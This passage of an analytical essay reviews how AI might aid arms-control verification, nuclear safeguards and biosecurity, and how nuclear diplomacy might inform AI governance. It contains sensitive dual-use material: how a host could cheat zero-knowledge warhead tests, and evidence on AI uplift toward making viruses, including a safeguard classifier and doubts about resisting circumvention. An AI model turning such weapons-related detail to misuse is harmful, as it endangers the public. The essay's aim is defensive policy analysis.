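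New technology does not always make arms control agreements easier to reach. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual-Use Deception* (2023), an article that Shaw and colleagues cite, argue that arms control has better prospects when the parties can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A missile silo has no civilian use, so a photograph may be enough to identify it. A precision lathe could make parts for cars or for centrifuges, so an inspector has to look much more closely to find out which. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how far a technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, because close inspection of a widely integrated technology exposes other secrets. AI should therefore help most where it makes a weapon or weapons programme easier to identify without revealing much else.

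### Searching trade records for weapons programmes

NTI tried this in 2019 and 2020 with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a non-profit that analyses data on conflict and security. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the project, which tested whether analysts could find front companies for nuclear programmes using only public trade data.

The data came from bills of lading, the shipping documents that name the sender and recipient of each cargo. Searching them for controlled goods did not work well because the product categories are too broad to separate nuclear equipment from ordinary machinery, so the analysts traced companies instead. They began with buyers that governments had linked to a country's nuclear programme, identified those buyers' foreign suppliers, and looked for other companies in that country that used the same suppliers.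 When C4ADS did this for Pakistan, 55 known companies and 36,000 shipments led to 3,080 new "entities of concern". While the research was under way, the United States put at least six of them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. Most of the 3,080 may have been innocent, since a pump manufacturer that sells to a weapons laboratory also sells to many other customers.

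That work was labour-intensive, so the team brought in machine learning. One model matched variations in company names. A record might list "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." as "Big Tech Electric", which a simple search would miss. The model also used addresses, goods and trading partners. It captured 12,000 additional shipments, roughly doubled the number flagged, and saved analysts 200 hours. In one weekly batch it picked out 46 of 6,179 shipments, and human reviewers found two false positives in about an hour.

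According to the executive summary, the project found twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. The detailed results are more modest, because the doubling applies to shipments by companies already known. Finding these shipments would help a customs office, but it is not the same as discovering new smugglers.

The team looked for new leads with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The engineers trained it on trade records that excluded the known nuclear buyers, so it reconstructed ordinary shipments more accurately than unusual ones. They then ran it on all 4.3 million rows and examined the shipments with large reconstruction errors, which produced 50 new leads. One was a company that had imported lathes, valves and heat exchangers. It was about half an hour from an enrichment site and had no trace online or in corporate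 registries. The manual method had missed the company because it had no recorded trade with known buyers. The US government later acted against two of its suppliers.

During the project, the United States listed four companies from the autoencoder's 50 leads, and at least ten from all the methods together. Arterburn and colleagues do not report how many of the other 46 leads proved real, and nobody can count the networks that the model missed. Four out of 50 is a good result from millions of mostly ordinary shipments, but a listing reflects a government's judgement about a company, which may be wrong. The team also left for later any tests of how the autoencoder would perform on data that changes every week and what smugglers or their governments would do to defeat it. A government could, for example, stop publishing the records.

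Little seems to have followed the pilot. NTI's project page, *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data*, lists no result after the 2021 report, and the FutureSafe study used the same pilot as its example four years later. Other researchers have applied trade data to related problems. Gunn and three other data scientists helped C4ADS search it for Russian parties that ship to foreign militaries, and Lee, Lim and Yim, in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used it to estimate proliferation risks from nuclear power. Neither project is the permanent monitoring service that the pilot's backers had in mind. Since AI has improved greatly since then, the obstacles are probably money, access to data and institutions' reluctance to change how they work.

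### Finding a missile plant from a propaganda video

In April 2012 North Korea paraded six large missiles on Chinese-made trucks. China said that it had sold only the bare vehicles, supposedly for logging, and that North Korea had added the launching equipment. Lewis, Hanham and Lee tested this claim with public information in *That Ain’t My Truck* (2014).

Their main clue was a North Korean propaganda film that showed missile launchers inside a factory for a few seconds. The hall had a row of high windows along one side, irregular windows at one end and a raised section of roof. The team rebuilt the interior in SketchUp, a free 3D modelling program, and used the model to work out what the building should look like from outside.

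The team still had to decide where to search. Defectors' accounts, some of them on Korean-language websites, pointed to a stretch of river valley about ten kilometres long. Amateur maps showed anti-aircraft missiles guarding part of it, so the team started there and soon found a matching building on Google Earth. Older images revealed that North Korea had rebuilt the roof between 2004 and 2011. A model of the missile showed that it could stand upright under the new roof but not under the old one. The team then bought a satellite photograph taken at a low angle, and the spacing of the windows matched the film. They concluded that North Korea had added the launchers there, which supported that part of China's story. One clip did not match, and the researchers suggested that it came from a nearly identical building nearby.

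AI can now do much of this work. Language models can read and compare defectors' accounts in Korean and write the code for a 3D model. Models trained on both text and images can search photographs for a described roof or row of windows. Shaw and colleagues expect such searches to become automatic, so that one analyst could examine hundreds of sites. People would still have to judge whether the film was genuine and what to make of the clip that did not fit. The analysts also depended on North Korea's carelessness, and a government that knows about these methods can hide the background by filming in front of a curtain.

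### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Finding a factory is easier than confirming that an object in a container is a nuclear warhead. If a treaty required a country to dismantle 500 warheads, the country could dismantle 500 dummies and hide the real ones. An inspector could detect this by taking a detailed image of each object, but the image would reveal how to build the weapon. Earlier proposals put a computer between the detector and the inspector and let it display only a green or red light. Each side then had to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer.

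In 2014, physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way round this in *Nature*. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has done so. Alice then empties the two bags into the tenth pair, one into each bucket. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out what it was.

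For warheads, tiny bubbles take the place of the marbles. They form in a detector when neutrons pass through it. The detector contains no electronics, so neither side can hack it. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployed weapon, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The host country puts this warhead and the ones to be checked into sealed containers.
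2. Both sides agree on a target reading, which is the number of bubbles that a neutron beam would produce with nothing in its way.
3. The inspector announces the angle of each measurement and the positions of the detectors.
4. The host, which knows how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through, secretly preloads each detector with the number of bubbles needed to make up the difference.
5. The inspector decides which preloaded detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the object under test.
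6. The two sides switch on the beam, wait for the agreed dose and count the bubbles.

Suppose the target is 5,000 bubbles and that, at one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 3,000. The host preloads the detector there with 2,000. A genuine warhead then gives a reading of about 5,000, which the inspector knew in advance, so she learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 3,500 bubbles gives a reading of 5,500.

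Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. The square root of 5,000 is about 71, so the fake's count is roughly seven standard deviations too high, which would almost never happen by chance. The host also has to add random variation to the preload. The variances of the two parts, here 2,000 and 3,000, then add up to 5,000 whatever the split, so the noise doesn't reveal the split either.

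A dishonest host could preload the fake's detector with 1,500 instead, to bring its total to 5,000. The inspector's choice in step 5 guards against this. If she puts that detector behind the reference warhead, it shows 4,500, and the fake, with the honest detector, shows 5,500. The host has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in a single round and about one in 32 over five rounds. In a talk, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

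The method has worked on a small scale. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built "warheads" from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, using no nuclear material. They compared the objects using seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles. The genuine copy gave a flat reading. The test clearly exposed a fake with its left and right sides swapped, and others with a steel cube added or removed. The result was less certain when the team replaced one steel cube with aluminium. It had about a 1.3% probability of arising by chance, and they recommended more measurements or a stricter test.

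Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raised more practical doubts in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The procedure shows only that the objects match the reference, so if the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of a trusted warhead for years. Each measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours, so repetition takes much longer than in cryptography. Mistakes can also leak secrets. If a warhead is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the readings. If someone forgets to switch on the beam, the detector in the paper's example shows 2,000, the number the host wanted to hide.

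Physicists have since tested alternatives. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with slower neutrons, which make isotopes easier to tell apart. The host places an extra filter in the beam, so the inspector sees only the warhead and filter combined. Work of this kind continued with *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), but no treaty currently exists under which anyone could use these methods.

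None of this requires AI, and the designers have good reason to keep the equipment simple. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, describes another inspection device, which uses the 6502 processor from the 1970s because nobody designing a chip then would have planted a back door for spying on warhead inspections. A large neural network is much harder to inspect. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* tries to combine the two approaches, using encryption that lets a network analyse data without decrypting them, but both countries would still have to trust the network.

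### From one warhead to a whole arsenal

The FutureSafe study takes the zero-knowledge idea much further. One interviewee proposed proving to a rival that an entire base or arsenal was within agreed limits. Another imagined attaching RuBee tags, low-power wireless labels that work in harsh conditions, to large numbers of nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues also suggest using a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter, to show that the alert status of nuclear forces had not changed.

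Suppose a country declares 200 warheads at a base. A computer on the base would collect the position of every tag and produce a mathematical proof that all 200 were inside the boundary. The other country could check the proof without learning which bunker held which warhead. In a crisis, a government that saw trucks leaving a rival's base could confirm within minutes that the warheads were still there, and would have less reason to put its own forces on alert.

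The mathematics is the easy part, because such a proof would cover only the tags and not the warheads. An inspector would still need something like the neutron test to confirm that each tag was on a real weapon, and a seal to show that nobody had moved the tag. Undeclared warheads would have no tags. Military officers would also have to accept a radio transmitter next to every nuclear weapon, and they would want to examine each transmitter very carefully. The idea comes from interviews and has not yet been demonstrated.

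### AI in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses AI routinely in its safeguards work. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and its workload is growing. Cameras film nuclear material between inspections, and somebody has to review the footage.

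In January 2025 the agency brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss the subject. Its report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), notes that AI already saves time in reviewing surveillance footage and picking out relevant public information. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how the agency also uses AI on satellite images and scientific papers to check whether countries have declared all their nuclear activities. The Vienna report says, however, that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a country is complying.

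The clearest figures come from the European Union, whose own inspectorate, Euratom, works alongside the IAEA. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that inspectors train to recognise relevant activity. It cut the number of events needing close human review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, and Euratom is now introducing it across the EU. The centre, which developed the tool, reports that it still catches everything important but gives no figures on missed events, which matter more than the reduction in review. IAEA staff helped write a technical paper on the tool by Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues.

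Newer systems need less training. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes software built on models that handle both text and images, so a reviewer can search footage by typing a description. During a training exercise, the software processed the images overnight and had results ready for the final day.

Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, also sees a diplomatic benefit. Countries resist discussing AI in nuclear command, but they might agree on its value for safeguards, which could lead to limited talks on harder subjects. The idea is sensible, though safeguards are less neutral than Alvira assumes. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has had to deny that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform", according to a meeting summary on Citizen Portal. He said AI helps filter and order information, while people carry out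 inspections and draw the conclusions.

Iran shows how little AI can do without access, since software cannot review footage from cameras that have been removed. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from the country by the end of June 2025, after military attacks that month (IAEA, 2026). According to Georgia Tech, Iran also removed monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls, and satellites alone can hardly detect changes inside such buildings. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* reports that in 2026 the agency could not verify the amount or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

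### False alarms, forgeries and opaque accusations

Violations are rare, so even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one shipment in 100,000 serves a weapons programme, and a model catches every one while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 4.3 million shipments, it would flag 43 real cases and about 43,000 innocent ones. If the model ranks its results, analysts can investigate only the top few, as NTI and C4ADS did, but they will miss some real cases. For early-warning systems, Shaw and colleagues propose requiring several different models to agree. The same rule could help here if the models do not make the same errors.

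Forgery is a growing problem for open-source work in particular. The Oak Ridge paper warns of AI-generated false information and manipulated satellite images. A government could release a fake factory video to mislead analysts about the factory's location, or fabricate evidence that a rival was cheating. The best protection is to compare sources that no single forger could control at once. In the North Korean case, a forger would have had to fake the film, the defectors' accounts and several years of commercial satellite images, and make them all agree.

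A country accused of cheating will also ask how the accuser knows. If the answer is that a neural network gave it a high score, the country can dismiss the charge, and neutral governments may well agree. The IAEA's workshop report acknowledges this "black box" problem. It also treats hallucinations (plausible but false answers) as inevitable in current generative AI, and recommends smaller, more transparent models for some tasks.

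This objection is decisive against using AI to make judgments, but much weaker against using it to find leads. Anyone can compare the windows in the propaganda film with those in the satellite photograph, whether a person or a machine noticed the building first. Similarly, a trade model can flag a suspicious company, and investigators can then look for contracts, registrations and photographs that would be valid evidence without the model.

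### Sensors that verify missiles can also target them

The hardest objection is that better monitoring could weaken countries' second-strike capability and so make nuclear war more likely. A sensor network that could count all mobile launchers would also provide the locations needed to target them. Lewis and colleagues published the coordinates of the North Korean plant to the nearest second of latitude and longitude. The plant is a fixed target, but the same skills applied quickly enough to launchers on the road would threaten North Korea's ability to retaliate.

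The danger is greatest for countries with small arsenals. A country with 1,500 deployed warheads can reveal where some of them are and still be confident it could retaliate, while a country with a few dozen may depend on secrecy. This is one reason to doubt that better sensors alone would bring China into arms control.

Negotiators can reduce the risk by limiting what inspectors see and when. A count taken on an agreed day, or data released after a delay, can confirm the size of a force without helping anyone to attack it, because the launchers will have moved. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), on checking satellites for nuclear weapons, similarly proposes an annual quota of inspections, advance notice, and a period in which the target satellite holds its orbit. The inspecting satellites would probably need inspection themselves, on the ground, to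 assure everyone that they were harmless. Zero-knowledge methods reveal the least, since in principle they prove the size of a force and disclose nothing else.

These restraints cover only the sensors that a treaty controls. Armed forces have strong reasons to use AI to find one another's missiles, with or without a treaty. Supporters of AI-assisted arms control can reasonably reply that if missiles are becoming easier to find anyway, countries may as well use that to verify treaties. But a government that fears for its missiles is more likely to hide them better or build more of them than to let inspectors in.

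## The view that the mission should widen to other weapons AI could help build

The work described so far concerns weapons that governments already have. Nuclear-risk organisations have also spent decades trying to stop anyone else from getting them, by guarding dangerous materials, looking for suspicious buyers and persuading scientists to accept controls. Some of their staff argue that they should now apply this experience to any weapon of mass destruction that AI could help someone build. They worry most about biological weapons, which need no rare material and could spread far beyond the place of attack.

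### How NTI came to work on biology

Ted Turner and Sam Nunn were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons when they founded NTI. But Margaret Hamburg, the first head of NTI's biological work, said in an NTI anniversary interview that Nunn had worked in Congress on securing the former Soviet Union's weapons and knew how large its biological weapons programmes had been. Nunn also feared that advances in biology would put such weapons within reach of terrorists.

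The programme covered natural outbreaks from the start, because many of the same systems detect and contain an epidemic whatever its cause. Early projects included a disease-surveillance network among Middle Eastern countries that distrusted one another, and a fund that let the World Health Organization investigate outbreaks without first raising money. NTI also sponsored a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology and terrorism, which is a closer precedent for the AI work. NTI credits the report with changing how the US government oversees legitimate research that could be misused.

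Not all of the nuclear experience applies to biological weapons. Nuclear security depends on the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which few people have a good reason to hold and which inspectors can measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the materials and technology for biological weapons often overlap with those of ordinary research. Dangerous microbes also occur in nature and multiply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975, has no inspectorate like the IAEA.

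The search for a chokepoint, a step that a weapon-maker can hardly avoid and that a few suppliers control, does carry over from nuclear work. Uranium enrichment is the classic nuclear example. In biology, NTI focuses on the companies that make DNA to order and, increasingly, on the developers of the most capable biological AI models.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI's AI work took shape with *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), which drew on interviews with experts in both fields. They disagreed about how much risk AI posed and which tools were the most dangerous. NTI recommended an international forum where they could work on the problem together.

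NTI held the first meeting online in April 2024. More than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. One participant said countries without advanced AI should have a say because its benefits will take investment, "but the risks will come for free". NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* now also lists members from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and the vaccine coalition CEPI.

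The Forum's main public appeal is NTI's 2025 *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which has 43 named signatories. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The signatories fear that AI could give less skilled people the knowledge and troubleshooting help to make a known pathogen, and could let skilled people design one worse than any in nature. They thought designing such a pathogen might be feasible within a few years without sufficient guardrails. AI could also weaken defences such as vaccines and disease surveillance.

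The signatories call on governments, companies, academics and donors to develop rules and technical protections, but set no deadlines and propose no bans. NTI added more specific requests, asking funders to pay for research on protections and consider biosecurity when choosing projects, and governments to spread best practices through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. NTI also organised *A Call to Action* (2025), a lunchtime event in Geneva, to present the statement to diplomats at a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Such events can inform negotiators but have no formal part in their decisions.

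The 2026 work is more concrete. In February, after unofficial "Track 2" talks, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. They also agreed that nobody should create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. NTI's background in arms control helped, since it already knew how to hold such talks with a rival country. But the statement binds neither government, and it covers misuse by terrorists and other private actors, not government weapons programmes.

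State programmes may matter more. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary from September 2026, suggests that perceptions of AI, rather than its real capabilities, may drive the risk of bioweapons. A government that believed a rival was designing new weapons with AI might start its own programme even if the belief was false, a pattern nuclear specialists know well from the Cold War.

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, set up a working group on how to test models for dangerous biological abilities. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model because they give it different tools or ask it different questions, and readers may mistake this for a difference between models. The group, with members from China, the EU, Britain and the United States, will draft a minimum standard for reporting results. According to its project overview, none of these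 evaluations directly measures biological risk. A test can show that a model answers hard questions about viruses, but not whether anyone will use the answers to hurt people.

### Managed access, built-in protections and DNA screening

Biological AI models are trained on data such as protein structures and genomes to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. A tool that estimates how readily a new virus will spread could guide a vaccine developer, but it could also help someone make the virus worse. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, therefore proposes that developers check who their users are and ask for more evidence when the danger is greater.

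Their framework has four risk levels. Anyone may download the tools at the lowest level, but users of tools at the other three have to show that they are legitimate. A developer can ask for less evidence if it keeps the model on its own computers and lets people query it over the internet, because it can then watch how they use the model and withdraw access. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can query a version online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

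A developer cannot take a model back once it has released everything openly, and users can strip out any protections. But restricting access too tightly can shut out honest scientists, particularly those at small institutions or in poorer countries who lack the usual credentials. Carter and Butchello therefore want clear and consistent criteria for access. CEPI is working on the same problem for its own AI system for vaccine development, and discussed it at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

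Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's biological programme, also favours managing access to the data people could use to train new models. Yassif thinks removing information that is already public would be futile and would harm public health, and that the better target is the very large datasets laboratories will produce in the coming years. Nobody has yet settled how much of that data to restrict.

Developers can also build protections into the models, such as leaving dangerous viral sequences out of the training data or having the model refuse certain requests. But nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a filter cannot reliably tell a harmful design from a harmless one. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) concludes that developers should rely on checking their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This strengthens the case for managed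 access, though a customer check would not stop a respected scientist with bad intentions.

DNA screening comes later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening was voluntary in the United States when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February 2026 to require it, which NTI endorsed. AI researchers and the heads of several DNA companies signed a later open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

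The praise may be tempered partly because AI can design sequences that work like a known threat but look different. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that analysts raised this problem about the Senate bill, and that current proposals would explore screening sequences by function instead. NTI is developing a standard label to show DNA companies what an AI-designed sequence is for. It should help with orders from honest customers, though others could lie about a sequence's purpose.

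RAND (2026) recommends nine measures that work together, because each has gaps. They include managed access, monitoring for misuse and a faster response to outbreaks. Restrictions on materials and information may stop a lone attacker, but a state or a rich group can often work around them and is more likely to be deterred by the risk of getting caught.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

NTI states that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards, which here means any protections against misuse, not the IAEA's inspections. The figure matches a 2025 count by Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. They collected data on more than 360 models and counted a model as having safeguards if its developer had filtered the data, evaluated the risks, made the model refuse some requests or controlled access.

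A larger count gives almost the same result. For Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, researchers searched the scientific literature for models released since September 2024, used language models to sift about 34,000 results, and identified 1,196 models. They found documented safeguards in 3.2% of these models overall, but in 95% of the frontier language models and 1.4% of the others.

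The number reflects how rarely developers report protections, but it is a poor measure of danger. Many of these models pose little risk, and under NTI's framework the least risky should be open to everyone. The count also doesn't measure whether safeguards work, and it may miss some, since staff checked every reported safeguard by hand but relied on software for most of the other entries. The share of high-risk models with effective protection would be more useful, but calculating it requires agreed risk levels, which NTI is still developing.

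### Could AI help someone build a nuclear weapon?

Some writers treat nuclear and biological weapons alike. The Ash Center's *Weaponized AI* claims that AI lowers the barriers to both and lets terrorist groups build such weapons "with minimal resources". This is implausible for nuclear weapons. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a group would still need nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply. Guarding that material works just as well against a group that has AI.

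A government with factories and engineers could gain more. AI could speed up ordinary engineering work, help train new staff, or make it easier to hide purchases from the kind of trade analysis that NTI tested. Some of the FutureSafe interviewees also worried about new enrichment methods. Although all of this would shorten the work, the government would still need to carry out a large project.

The US government has nevertheless taken the possibility seriously. From April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear warheads, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. After a year it gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that reads conversations and labels them as worrying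 or harmless.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. All the errors were misses, and a 5.2% miss rate produces a 3.8% overall error rate only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 400 prompts in total, about 110 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on 110 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, which would be far too high for a service with millions of users, almost none of whom want to build a bomb.

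Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic, where it did raise false alarms. For instance, it flagged conversations about events in the Middle East until a second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well but published no error rates for real use. The company planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

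Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the effort "security theater". Khlaaf argues that Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal if it never had access to any. That is a good reason to think the danger was always small, but a model can still gather and explain scattered public facts, and a company without clearance cannot judge which combinations matter. The classifier seems an inexpensive precaution against an unlikely event. Building it also required classified knowledge, so private nuclear-risk organisations could not have done it.

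### What AI companies' safety frameworks cover

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, but biology gets the most attention. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and left nuclear and radiological ones for further research.

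*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI put new models in equivalent risk tiers, judging that the models could meaningfully help people with some technical background but could not replace an expert in developing a new catastrophic weapon. Teran adds that Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic biological risk "very low but not negligible", and that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests such models, was unsure how well OpenAI's protections would withstand attempts to get round them.

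Companies have started to report misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases that might have supported bioweapons development, including research on making viruses more infectious to people. The users were scientists outside the United States, and the company banned their accounts, according to Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*. Bioweapons work can look much like legitimate research, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they suggest that companies should watch trained scientists as well as novices, who are the focus of most tests.

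The frameworks have a further weakness. Several experts told Teran that the field has produced many tests without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Each company can therefore report a worrying score and still decide for itself whether to release the model.

### How much does AI help an attacker?

Critics of this work object that AI's help to attackers is mostly hypothetical. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but answering questions differs from doing laboratory work.

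The best test of the difference is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Those with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant across all participants. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

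AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, weakens the reassuring reading of the Active Site trial. They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing a design step that could be done entirely on a computer, but only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the failures that seemed to come from poor laboratory technique may have begun with bad advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make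 several of the same mistakes. Nobody can tell how many of the other participants would have succeeded with better advice.

Scientists still disagree about the overall danger. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that today's chatbots have had a "relatively limited" effect on the risk, and he worries more about future models trained on biological data. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published by the Bulletin of the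 Atomic Scientists, that they are a reason to build layered defences before anyone demonstrates something worse.

The trial is now a poor guide to what AI can do, because the models it tested are more than a year old. Test scores are also poor evidence that novices can make weapons with AI's help. The case for screening DNA orders does not depend on whether they can, because screening also works against attackers who do not use AI. Restrictions on AI models are harder to justify without better evidence, because they mainly burden honest researchers.

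### Does a wider mission weaken nuclear work?

Another objection is that work on biology takes time away from nuclear weapons when arms control is collapsing and money for the field is short. At NTI the trade-off is smaller than it looks, because the biological programme has attracted its own donors, and much of their money would probably not have gone to nuclear work. The Open Philanthropy Project, for example, gave NTI $6 million over three years specifically for biosecurity, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for the managed-access framework.

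Leaders' time and public attention are harder to divide. NTI's president can raise only a few subjects in a meeting with a senator. Biosecurity already has many specialist organisations, and governments and companies are starting to spend far more on it than NTI could. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

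NTI can justify its biological work because it has 25 years of experience, its own experts and contacts in China that many newer groups lack. An organisation that employs only nuclear specialists would have to start from nothing, and would do more good by securing plutonium and enriched uranium.

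## The view that nuclear diplomacy and institutions can help govern AI

Many nuclear organisations employ people who have negotiated with hostile governments over a dangerous technology. Some of these specialists want to help govern frontier AI, including systems unrelated to weapons.

The best argument for this view is that rival governments have limited nuclear dangers for decades without trusting each other. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts. Only nine have them today. People who worked on nuclear diplomacy know things that few AI specialists have needed to learn, such as how to report an accident without revealing secrets and how to keep talks going when relations collapse.

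They may also know the officials they would negotiate with. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its Department of Arms Control, along with nuclear weapons and missiles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, whereas Washington divides the subject among several agencies. These skills and contacts would be useful even if critics of the nuclear analogy are right that AI has little in common with a bomb.

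### Andrew Jones's argument

Andrew Jones argued for this wider role in the commentary that the European Leadership Network published in April 2025. The network itself takes no position. Jones starts from the similarities between nuclear technology and AI. Both have civilian and military uses, could cause mass destruction, and can draw countries into an arms race that makes crises harder to manage. Some AI experts have already borrowed from nuclear deterrence. In their theory of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", countries refrain from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Jones calls the comparison provocative and concludes that countries need rules before anyone tests the theory.

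Jones wants nuclear experts to help AI companies refine their safety frameworks, and to invite company staff to policy workshops and Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. The experts could also advise on the design of international institutions, and share with the United Nations and the international summits on military AI what they have learned from building norms between rivals. Jones accepts that governments do not control AI and that nobody can yet reliably verify limits on it, but thinks this makes nuclear experts' help more necessary.

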